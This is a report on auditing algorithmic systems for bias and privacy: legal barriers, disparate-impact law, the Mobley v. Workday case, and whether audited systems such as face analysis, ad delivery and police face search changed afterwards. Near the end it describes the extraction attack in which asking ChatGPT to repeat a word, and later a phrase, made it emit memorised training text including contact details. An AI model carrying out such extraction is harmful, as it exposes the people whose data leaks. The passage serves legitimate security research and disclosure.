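A company could also use cryptography to address the risk that auditors and customers get answers from different models. A zero-knowledge proof lets it show the auditor that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. The company could publish a fingerprint of its model, then prove that the same model produced both its answers to the auditor and its decisions about customers.

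Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe several early versions. One proves that a company trained a decision tree fairly, another allows an audit without revealing the model or the data, and a third certifies fairness on the data a system receives in use. These methods generally need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing. Auditors could instead rely on secure hardware that runs a model in a protected part of a chip, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

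Regulation does not yet support zero-knowledge proofs, according to Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues. A proof also covers only the calculation it describes. If the test applicants differ from real applicants, the result will be misleading even if the company proves that it calculated the gap correctly.

### Legal barriers in the United States

Auditors who work without a company's consent may break its terms of service. Consumer Reports reviewed US law in 2022 and found that these terms can forbid researchers from logging in with a volunteer's account, even if the volunteer agrees. But some courts have refused to uphold contracts that prevented people from publishing test results, and a federal law protects consumers who write honest reviews.

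Breaking a website's terms may also expose a researcher to a charge of computer misuse. The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed to deal with hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled that someone with permission to use a database did not violate the Act by using it for an unauthorised purpose. Consumer Reports considered the decision helpful but not conclusive, because another court might rule differently on different facts and the states have their own hacking laws.

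Auditors also face risks under copyright law. Federal law forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted material, which may include software. A researcher who rebuilds a training set to test a model may also copy protected text or pictures.

A company can stop a study without going to court. Researchers at New York University asked Facebook users to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw. The team found that Facebook's public database often left out political advertisements. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which effectively ended the study. Consumer Reports recommended changing the hacking and copyright laws to protect good-faith research.

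### European rules on platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain data that a company might otherwise refuse to share. It also requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an annual independent audit, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. But because the Act applies to online platforms and search engines, it is of little use to someone auditing a bank's lending model or a welfare office's risk score. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite cases in which platforms delayed or failed to provide data they had promised or were legally required to share.

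The data that auditors do receive may be unsuitable. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) point out in *Access Denied* that companies mostly decide what an auditor receives. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms should anonymise personal data or replace names with codes, unless this would make the research impossible. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. They found that removing or blurring details in individual records could make estimates of group disparities much less accurate, even though estimating these disparities is one of an auditor's simplest tasks.

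Releasing only totals can sometimes protect privacy with less loss of accuracy. Suppose a company releases only the number of people selected and rejected in each of two groups, after adding enough random noise to guarantee differential privacy with an ε of 1. The noise would typically change each number by one or two people. That would hardly affect the selection rate of a group of 500, but it could move the rate of a group of ten by 10 or 20 percentage points. An auditor with only these totals also could not split the results by job or check whether the company had counted the right people.

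## What does an audit result prove in law?

What an audit result proves in law depends on what each side has to prove. American and European law both allow claims of disparate impact (called indirect discrimination in Europe), but the claimant usually has to prove more in the United States.

### The three steps of an American case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps that courts generally follow in a disparate impact case:

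1. The claimant shows that a practice, such as using a screening tool, has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can reply that the practice is a business necessity, meaning that it demonstrably serves an important and legitimate goal.
3. The claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same goal without undue hardship to the employer.

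Courts have used a similar sequence for lenders.

At the first step, the claimant can use a comparison of selection rates, but must also identify a specific practice and show that it caused the disparity. An audit that pools many employers' records, as some of New York's do, may reveal a disparity without showing that a particular employer's use of the tool produced it. At the second step, the employer needs different evidence, for example that people with high scores later do the job better. The third step requires evidence about models that the employer did not use.

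A name-swap test fits this sequence less well. If a tool scores the same résumé lower under a Black-sounding name, the result looks like disparate treatment, which an employer cannot defend as a business necessity. But disparate treatment usually requires intent, and Cen and colleagues point out that intent is hard to ascribe to a model. Some lawyers have begun to ask whether a model's written reasoning could serve as evidence of intent.

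The rules on age discrimination are less strict for employers. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. The claimant cannot overcome that defence just by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

### Why passing the four-fifths rule is not a defence

The four-fifths rule is a guide for enforcement agencies, and no statute makes it a safe harbour. Two cases show how an employer can satisfy it and still face a claim.

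In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required candidates for promotion to pass a written test. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this overall result, though it favoured Black candidates, was no defence against a claim by people who had failed the test. A favourable audit of an employer's final hiring decisions is therefore no defence against a claim by people rejected earlier by its screening software.

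The other case concerned hair tests for drugs in Boston's police department. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers' tests and 0.3% of white officers' tests came back positive. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the officers had still met the first step, because chance was a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Two years later, the court accepted that the test was related to the job but let the claim continue, because a jury could find that following up a positive hair test with urine tests would have been a workable alternative.

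### Federal enforcement since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The 2026 moves against the *Uniform Guidelines* continue this policy.

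An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, and so can states under their own laws. The practical loss is in federal investigations, because an agency can demand records before anyone goes to court, whereas a private claimant has to get past a motion to dismiss before obtaining much evidence.

### Testing as evidence in California

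California's employment rules on automated decision systems, which took effect on 1 October 2025, by contrast make anti-bias testing relevant both to a discrimination claim and to the defence. A court can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, what it found, and how the employer responded, as well as the absence of testing. The rules do not require employers to test, and a good result does not guarantee that the employer will win.

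Because an audit's quality and scope count, an employer that found no disparity among 40 applicants should get less credit than one that found none among 40,000. An employer that found a disparity and ignored it may be worse off than one that changed the tool in response.

Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, warns that a company that cites favourable test results in its defence risks losing the right to keep the underlying data confidential. It advises companies to keep tests done for legal advice separate from tests done to satisfy regulators, which could leave a company with one set of results for its lawyers and another for everyone else.

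### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring tools has run for almost four years without a ruling on whether the tools discriminate. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

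The court has asked for more evidence as the case has progressed. According to the law firm Proskauer, it dismissed the first complaint because Mobley's own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice. In July 2024 it allowed an amended version. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* reports that the judge relied on his failure to get any of the more than 100 jobs he applied for and his allegations that the tools were trained on biased data. She rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in choosing candidates. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that a spreadsheet an employer uses to filter out older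 applicants does not take part in that choice.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) required only "substantial allegations" that they had all faced the same policy, supported by a few declarations. Workday wanted a higher standard because the parties had already exchanged some evidence. Lin refused, partly because a company could then gain an advantage by withholding data until after the ruling. More than 15,000 people have joined.

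The applicants have had difficulty getting the data. In May 2026 another judge of the same court refused to order Workday to hand over its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants objected that Workday had advertised its testing in a public fact sheet. The judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege, and Lin upheld the ruling in June. That month a Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". Workday can therefore cite its testing in public without letting the applicants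 examine it.

The court also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records, which belong to the employers. The applicants must request them from each employer, and some employers told them to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), she noted that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value".

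The applicants have won several legal arguments in the meantime. Lin ruled in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. In June she allowed claims under California law, including claims by people who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

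On 14 September the applicants asked to turn the case into a full class action (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the filings, reports Workday's arguments that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and will look at the evidence more closely than she did in 2025.

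Workday also points out that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weak evidence against bias, because most applicants would report rejection or silence from both groups of employers even if the tools were biased. In 2024, Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, so about 92% of applications did not lead to an offer. A proper test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the feature on and off, but the applicants have struggled to get the records needed for this.

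### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

If a Title VII case reaches the third step, the claimant has to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative. Cen and colleagues describe how a claimant could fail to show this when the employer's tool uses large models to screen applications and video interviews. In their example, the claimant cannot afford to train a comparable model or collect the necessary data. The developer says that its data and model are trade secrets, and the judge agrees. Methods that work through every possible decision rule are practical only when applications consist of a few simple categories, so they do not help with free text or video.

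A claimant may be able to point to a rival product that works as well with a smaller disparity, but such a product may not exist. Some legal scholars would require developers to search for alternatives before deploying a model. Developers can do this much more cheaply than claimants because they already have the data.

A search can also produce an alternative that looks better only by chance. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 8 percentage points, and measures each gap with independent error (a standard error of 2 points). The smallest of the 20 measured gaps would be about 4.3 points on average. Both sides therefore need to check a proposed alternative on applicants whose data was not used in the search.

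### Estimating what a larger search would find

Cen and colleagues propose a way for a claimant to show, without building a better model, that one exists. They plot the gap between groups against the model's loss. The lowest loss that any model of a given size can achieve at each gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier cannot reduce its gap without becoming less accurate. If the employer's model is well above the frontier, a fairer model with the same loss should be possible.

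Tracing the frontier for a large model would normally mean training many large models. The paper's main result is a formula that lets the claimant use small ones instead. If Δ is the gap in average scores between two groups, the lowest possible loss is at most about

B + c × [−c′ ln(1 − u) − (1 − c′) ln u + c′u / (2(1 − u)) + (1 − c′)(1 − u) / (2u)], where u = c″ − Δ

The numbers c, c′ and c″ depend on the population the model is tested on. Only B depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Earlier research on large models suggests that B falls in a predictable way:

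B = B₀ + k(1/N^α + 1/D^β)

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training records. A larger model or dataset lowers every point on the curve by the same amount, so a claimant can learn the curve's shape from small models and then calculate how far to lower it.

The claimant trains small models with varying penalties for unequal scores, measures each model's loss and gap, and fits the formula to the best of them. The formula has seven unknown constants, so seven good small models could be enough, though more would be better. The employer would have to supply test data, a small sample of the training data, and the approximate size of its model and dataset.

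Suppose the employer's model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 12 points, and the claimant gets these results:

| Gap | Lowest loss, small models | Predicted lowest loss at the employer's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 8 points | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 12 points | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The last column predicts that the employer could have had a model with the same loss and a gap of only 8 points.

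Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 synthetic records, training models of several sizes with 100 different penalty settings. With one set of constants, the formula matched the frontiers closely but not perfectly. It did so even though the data broke one of its assumptions, that group membership is unrelated to the other inputs.

That is encouraging, but it is a long way from a real hiring tool. The experiment varied model size but not the amount of data. Several sets of constants fitted the same points and could give different predictions for a much larger model. The researchers describe the method as conservative, since small-scale searches usually miss the best models and the formula gives an upper limit on the loss. But they also suggest that a claimant might choose a curve entirely below the observed points, which would make the employer's model look further from the frontier.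 The method also measures average scores, whereas an employer's cut-off determines who gets an interview.

It is unclear whether a court would accept such an estimate as proof. The estimate may be more useful earlier in a case, to persuade a judge to order access to the model or its data.

### When monitor and company disagree: Upstart

Even full cooperation may not settle whether an alternative is good enough. Upstart, a US company, supplies banks with a model for approving and pricing personal loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, submitted loan enquiries that were identical except for the applicant's college. It reported that a graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would pay about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

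Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones, and it looked for alternatives with a smaller disparity. In its final report, in March 2024, the monitor said the two sides had reached an impasse over whether a less discriminatory model was a workable replacement, given its effect on accuracy.

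Statistics may not resolve such a dispute. Suppose an alternative model would raise the default rate from 5.0% to 5.1%, and each estimate has a margin of error of 0.2 points. The ranges overlap, so a monitor might call the two models equally good. But if both were tested on the same borrowers, the margin of error on the difference could be much smaller, perhaps 0.05 points, and the lender could show that the alternative is worse. On $1 billion of loans, the extra defaults would amount to about $1 million. Someone still has to decide whether a lender should bear that cost to approve more Black applicants, and no statute gives a figure. Because the monitorship was voluntary, no court ruled on the question.

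### How the burden shifts in Europe

Under the EU's equality directives, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate. If the alleged discrimination is indirect, it can do this by showing that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A practice is hard to defend as necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so it is mainly the defendant who has to show that no such alternative exists, whereas in the United States the claimant has to show that one does.

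Secrecy can also count against a company. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system, and women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, but that refusing to disclose anything can help establish a presumption of discrimination. A European claimant with black-box results could cite both rulings against a company that will not explain its model.

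The standard is also less predictable than a fixed ratio. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that whether a justification succeeds depends on all the circumstances of the case, so a company may not know in advance whether its practice is lawful.

### Facebook's job advertisements

Two European equality bodies applied these rules to Facebook in 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had bought job advertisements in several countries without asking Facebook to favour either sex, then checked Facebook's figures on who saw them. In the Netherlands, Facebook showed an advertisement for a receptionist overwhelmingly to women and one for a mechanic overwhelmingly to men. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In France, Global Witness and two women's groups complained to the Défenseur des droits, the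 national equality body.

These tests were simpler than the paired campaigns that researchers have run in the United States, and they could not separate the effect of Facebook's predictions from that of competition between advertisers. The complainants did not have to separate the two effects, because they needed only facts that suggested indirect discrimination, which Facebook's own audience figures provided.

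Meta, Facebook's owner, had answered earlier criticism by pointing to its limits on how advertisers can target job advertisements. This did not address the complaint, because the skew appeared when the advertiser had not targeted either sex. In February 2025 the Dutch institute found that Meta had not shown that its system avoided unlawful distinctions between men and women, and said the company should have monitored and adjusted the system. In October the French body found indirect sex discrimination and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was considering its options.

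Neither body can impose a fine, and neither decision is binding on Meta. A court could still treat the decisions as persuasive if someone sued over the same system.

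## Do systems change after an audit?

Some systems change after an audit, but auditors seldom go back to check. The best evidence comes from repeating the original test on both the audited system and similar unaudited ones, which indicate what would have happened without the audit. Retesting only the audited system may show an improvement but not the reason for it. A company's statement that it has fixed a problem is weaker evidence because no outsider has measured the result. Withdrawing a system ends any harm it was causing, but its replacement may be no fairer.

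### The companies that Gender Shades named

*Gender Shades* tested face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in May 2017 and published the results in February 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test on all three. For comparison, they added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The table gives the share of faces whose gender each service got wrong. (The 2017 figures for Microsoft and Face++ on darker-skinned women follow from the accuracy rates that AI News lists.)

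| Company | In the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

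All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group for which they had been highest. None of the companies reduced errors for that group by increasing them for another.

The whole industry might have been improving even without the audit. Amazon and Kairos count against this explanation, since their error rates for darker-skinned women in 2018 were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so they could have improved too, from even higher error rates. They are also only two companies, and Kairos is an imperfect comparison because its founder had responded publicly to the first study.

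The named companies might also have already been planning these updates. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving an advance copy of the study, which is quick for a rebuilt product. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. Still, IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates.

A third possibility is that the companies tuned their software to the test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but the published study described them well enough for a company to build a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

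The audit probably caused much of the improvement, or at least affected its timing. It is less clear how far the improvement extended beyond the task tested. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a later test on photographs of celebrities, in which the gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. Public audits of gender classification had already covered both companies. Clarifai, which those audits had not covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. But the audited companies still had large gaps on other face-analysis tasks.

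The repairs also intruded on people's privacy. IBM responded to the audit partly by building a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to the police. These decisions came during the mass protests for racial equality in the United States, so they are weak evidence of what the audit achieved by itself.

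### Changing what a health algorithm predicts

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs without using race, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores than their health warranted. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%.

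The developer confirmed the problem by repeating the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then changed the target from cost to an index that combined cost with health, keeping the data, inputs and training method the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

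Only the target changed, so that change almost certainly reduced the bias. The new model was tested on stored records, which showed that the developer could fix most of the problem, but the study did not measure whether hospitals then chose patients more fairly. Similarly, the IRS changed how it selected tax returns but had no results on racial disparities when its inspector general checked in 2025.

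### Meta's correction to housing advertisements

Three years after Ali and colleagues reported skewed ad delivery on Facebook, Meta settled a federal housing discrimination case. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing advertisements. The department later announced an agreement that set targets for the system and put it under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

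Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System. For each advertisement, it compares the share of showings that went to each group with a baseline, the group's share of all the advertisements that Meta recently showed to the targeted audience. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer. The settlement measures the remaining difference as

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |baseline share − actual share|

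If men and women should each get half the showings but men get only 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The variance by race must be no more than 10% for 81% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements and switching the correction on for one of each pair by labelling it as housing. They advertised other things, such as a hair product and golf, because Meta might have rejected a housing advertisement that was not labelled as housing. This tests the correction better than comparing Facebook before and after 2022, because much else also changed.

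The correction worked by the settlement's measure. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. Gender had less room for improvement because variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected advertisements. This makes those advertisements look closer to the baseline than they may have been. However, the change in the hair product advertisement's audience, from 60–65% Black to 43–44%, does not depend on the baseline.

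But the corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. A compliance check based on variance cannot detect this, because variance falls whether the favoured group's exposure drops or the other group's rises.

The measure also counts showings instead of people. If the baseline were half men and half women, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. And the measure counts all advertisements above the minimum size equally, so Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving out the largest 19%. Imana and colleagues estimated from about 33,000 political advertisements that this would exempt 79% of all showings. The settlement allows this, but they did not find that Meta had done it.

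Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but the court-ordered targets applied only to housing. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, its audience was still 55–60% Black, much closer to the uncorrected result than to the result under the housing label.

Imana and colleagues avoided the higher cost by splitting an advertisement's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group, for less money, than Meta's system did.

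### The disputed threshold in British police searches

British police search about 19 million custody photographs for people who resemble a suspect caught on camera. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each possible match a similarity score and can leave out those below a threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned at least one match 0.04% of the time for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Such an error puts a different person at risk, someone whose custody photograph resembles the suspect.

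At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in 3,914 searches. But it found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, down from 99.9% with no threshold, and it missed a larger share of Black people (13%) than of white people (9%) or Asian people (2%).

The absence of errors at 0.9 also doesn't rule out a low false match rate. If Black women accounted for about 590 of the searches, in line with their share of the volunteers, the result would rule out only a rate above about 0.5% for them. That limit would be higher if repeated photographs of the same 60 women gave similar results. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If each image were equally likely to cause a false match, a rate of 0.01% in the test would become about 1% in use.

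Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a higher threshold, but reversed the order a month later. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found police documents stating that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

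The 56% included wrong matches, so that fall doesn't measure how many suspects the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold to 0.9 lost only about 8% of the true matches. Photographs from security cameras are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, so real losses could have been far larger. The police could have checked a sample of the missing leads to see how many were right. Without such a check, neither side can know how many correct leads the police would have lost at the fairer setting. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

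Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the National Physical Laboratory's final report in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a page of parliamentary answers. The Home Office published the report that December. The privacy regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

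The Home Office replied that trained staff check every possible match, that police had reissued their guidance, and that it had bought a new algorithm with no significant differences between groups at suitable settings. Another Home Office summary records that the same laboratory tested the replacement, made by Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the old software dated from 2020 and that its maker had since updated it several times. An ordinary upgrade might therefore have reduced the problem years earlier.

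The staff checks proved unreliable. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and that some had acted on a match without making enough further enquiries. It also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

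Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee the police, said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plans for a law on police use of face recognition and an independent body with power to enforce standards.

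### Two Dutch systems that officials withdrew

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. From 2012 the agency that pays it, DUO, used a risk profile to decide whose living arrangements to investigate. Students got a higher risk score if they were young, attended vocational college or lived close to their parents. These factors don't include ethnicity, but they are more common among students with a migration background. In 2023 journalists contacted lawyers for accused students and reported that nearly all the students those lawyers represented had a migration background.

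The education minister stopped the use of the profile that year. The accounting firm PwC investigated and found indirect discrimination, and in 2024 the government apologised and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. For those students, this is the most complete remedy of any case here, but it came after the profile had been used for more than a decade.

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose welfare applications for investigation, and tested it for bias before relying on it. The first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers gave some of the training records more weight, which greatly reduced the gap on stored data. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications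 worth investigating, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

If the city had stopped after the second test on stored data, it could have announced a successful repair. The pilot is a good argument for repeating an audit on the people a system will actually assess. But abandoning the model returned the decisions to caseworkers, who can also be biased.

### Privacy audits and a patched chatbot

There is less evidence about whether systems change after privacy audits. The best-documented repair is to Backpropagation Clipping, whose developers added the missing noise after Tramèr and colleagues showed that its privacy guarantee was false.

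The makers of AI recruitment tools that the UK regulator audited accepted 97% of its recommendations in full and the rest in part, but the regulator's two accounts of how far they carried them out differ. In its press release, the regulator said it had followed up with the organisations and confirmed that its recommended actions "were implemented" (ICO). In its full report, it said only that auditors had followed up with "certain organisations" that had serious outstanding problems, and confirmed that these had done work towards implementing the recommendations. One audited company, quoted in the same press release, was still working on them.

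Neither account compares measurements from before and after the audits, such as how many tools still inferred applicants' ethnicity from their names. The ICO returned to the subject in *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers up to January 2026. It found that many employers probably let software make decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and that they needed more safeguards than they seemed to have. The earlier audits had examined the companies that make the tools, so this was not a repeat of them.

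OpenAI's response to a published extraction attack was quicker and narrower. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that when told to repeat a single word forever, ChatGPT eventually switched to other text, some of it copied from its training data. They spent about $200 to recover more than 10,000 distinct passages, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published in November. Soon afterwards ChatGPT began refusing such requests as a possible breach of its terms.

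Blocking requests to repeat a word did not remove the memorised text from the model. Security researchers at Dropbox soon found that asking it to repeat a phrase could still extract such text, and OpenAI then blocked that too. An auditor who retested only the published attack would have recorded the first fix as completely successful.

### Why the record looks better than it is

Published cases can overstate how often audits lead to change, because researchers and journalists choose which audits to write about, and an audit that changed something makes a better story. Suppose 20 of 100 audits lead to a real improvement. If researchers write up 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80, 60% of the published cases will be successes, compared with 20% of all audits. Some employers in New York also appear to have kept unfavourable audits private, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests to see whether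 the systems changed.

Chance can also produce an apparent improvement if auditors publicise only the worst result. Suppose 20 companies' tools all have a true gap of 8 percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The largest measured gap will average about 11.7 points, but a second test of that tool will average 8, so the gap will appear to shrink by almost a third. This does not explain the *Gender Shades* results, because its auditors published the figures for every company they tested and the falls were far larger than in this example.

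Companies also tend to fix only what was tested, as happened with gender classification, Meta's housing advertisements and prompts asking ChatGPT to repeat a word. Auditors who repeat only the original test will see the improvement but miss any related problems that remain. The simplest remedy is to repeat the original test and add a related one that the company did not expect.

Other errors understate the effect of audits. A company that fixes a fault before anyone publishes it leaves no record of success, and a competitor may improve its own product after reading about someone else's. Both effects are real, but they probably don't outweigh the errors that overstate it. Re-testing is rare even for famous audits, and most of the repairs described above were checked by one follow-up or none.

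### Which audits lead to accountability?

*AI auditing* (2024) compares audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. It concludes that only some of them lead to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that the institutions around an audit matter as well as its method.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines 40 cases in which an organisation abandoned an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. Campaigners typically discovered a harm and diagnosed its cause, then publicised the harm, argued with the organisation and got a decision, sometimes returning to earlier steps. Because all 40 algorithms were abandoned, the cases are useful for describing how campaigns succeed, but they can't show how often campaigns fail or whether the failed ones followed the same steps.

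Raji and Buolamwini credit several features of *Gender Shades* for the companies' improvements. The auditors were independent, gave the companies time to respond before publication, and named several competitors at once, so each company had a reason to avoid being the last to improve. This explanation is plausible, but one study cannot separate the effect of naming rivals from that of the newspaper coverage.

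Competition does little to make a public body change after an audit if it has no rivals. In these cases, the outcome depended more on who had the authority to order a change. A Dutch minister could stop the student checks. In Britain, the police chiefs who raised the threshold could also lower it, and the regulator that might have objected had not been told about the problem.

### Audit-washing

Critics worry that audits can make things worse by wrongly clearing harmful systems. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called this "audit-washing" in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute. A company can choose a friendly auditor, restrict the audit to its least controversial product, and advertise the result as if it covered everything. HireVue's press release about its narrow audit and the New York audit that used randomly generated scores both fit this description.

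Goodman and Trehu propose improving audits by specifying who may conduct them, what they must cover, why they are being done and how auditors should do them. Defenders of compulsory audits can add that researchers discovered the random scores only because New York's law had made the employer publish the audit.

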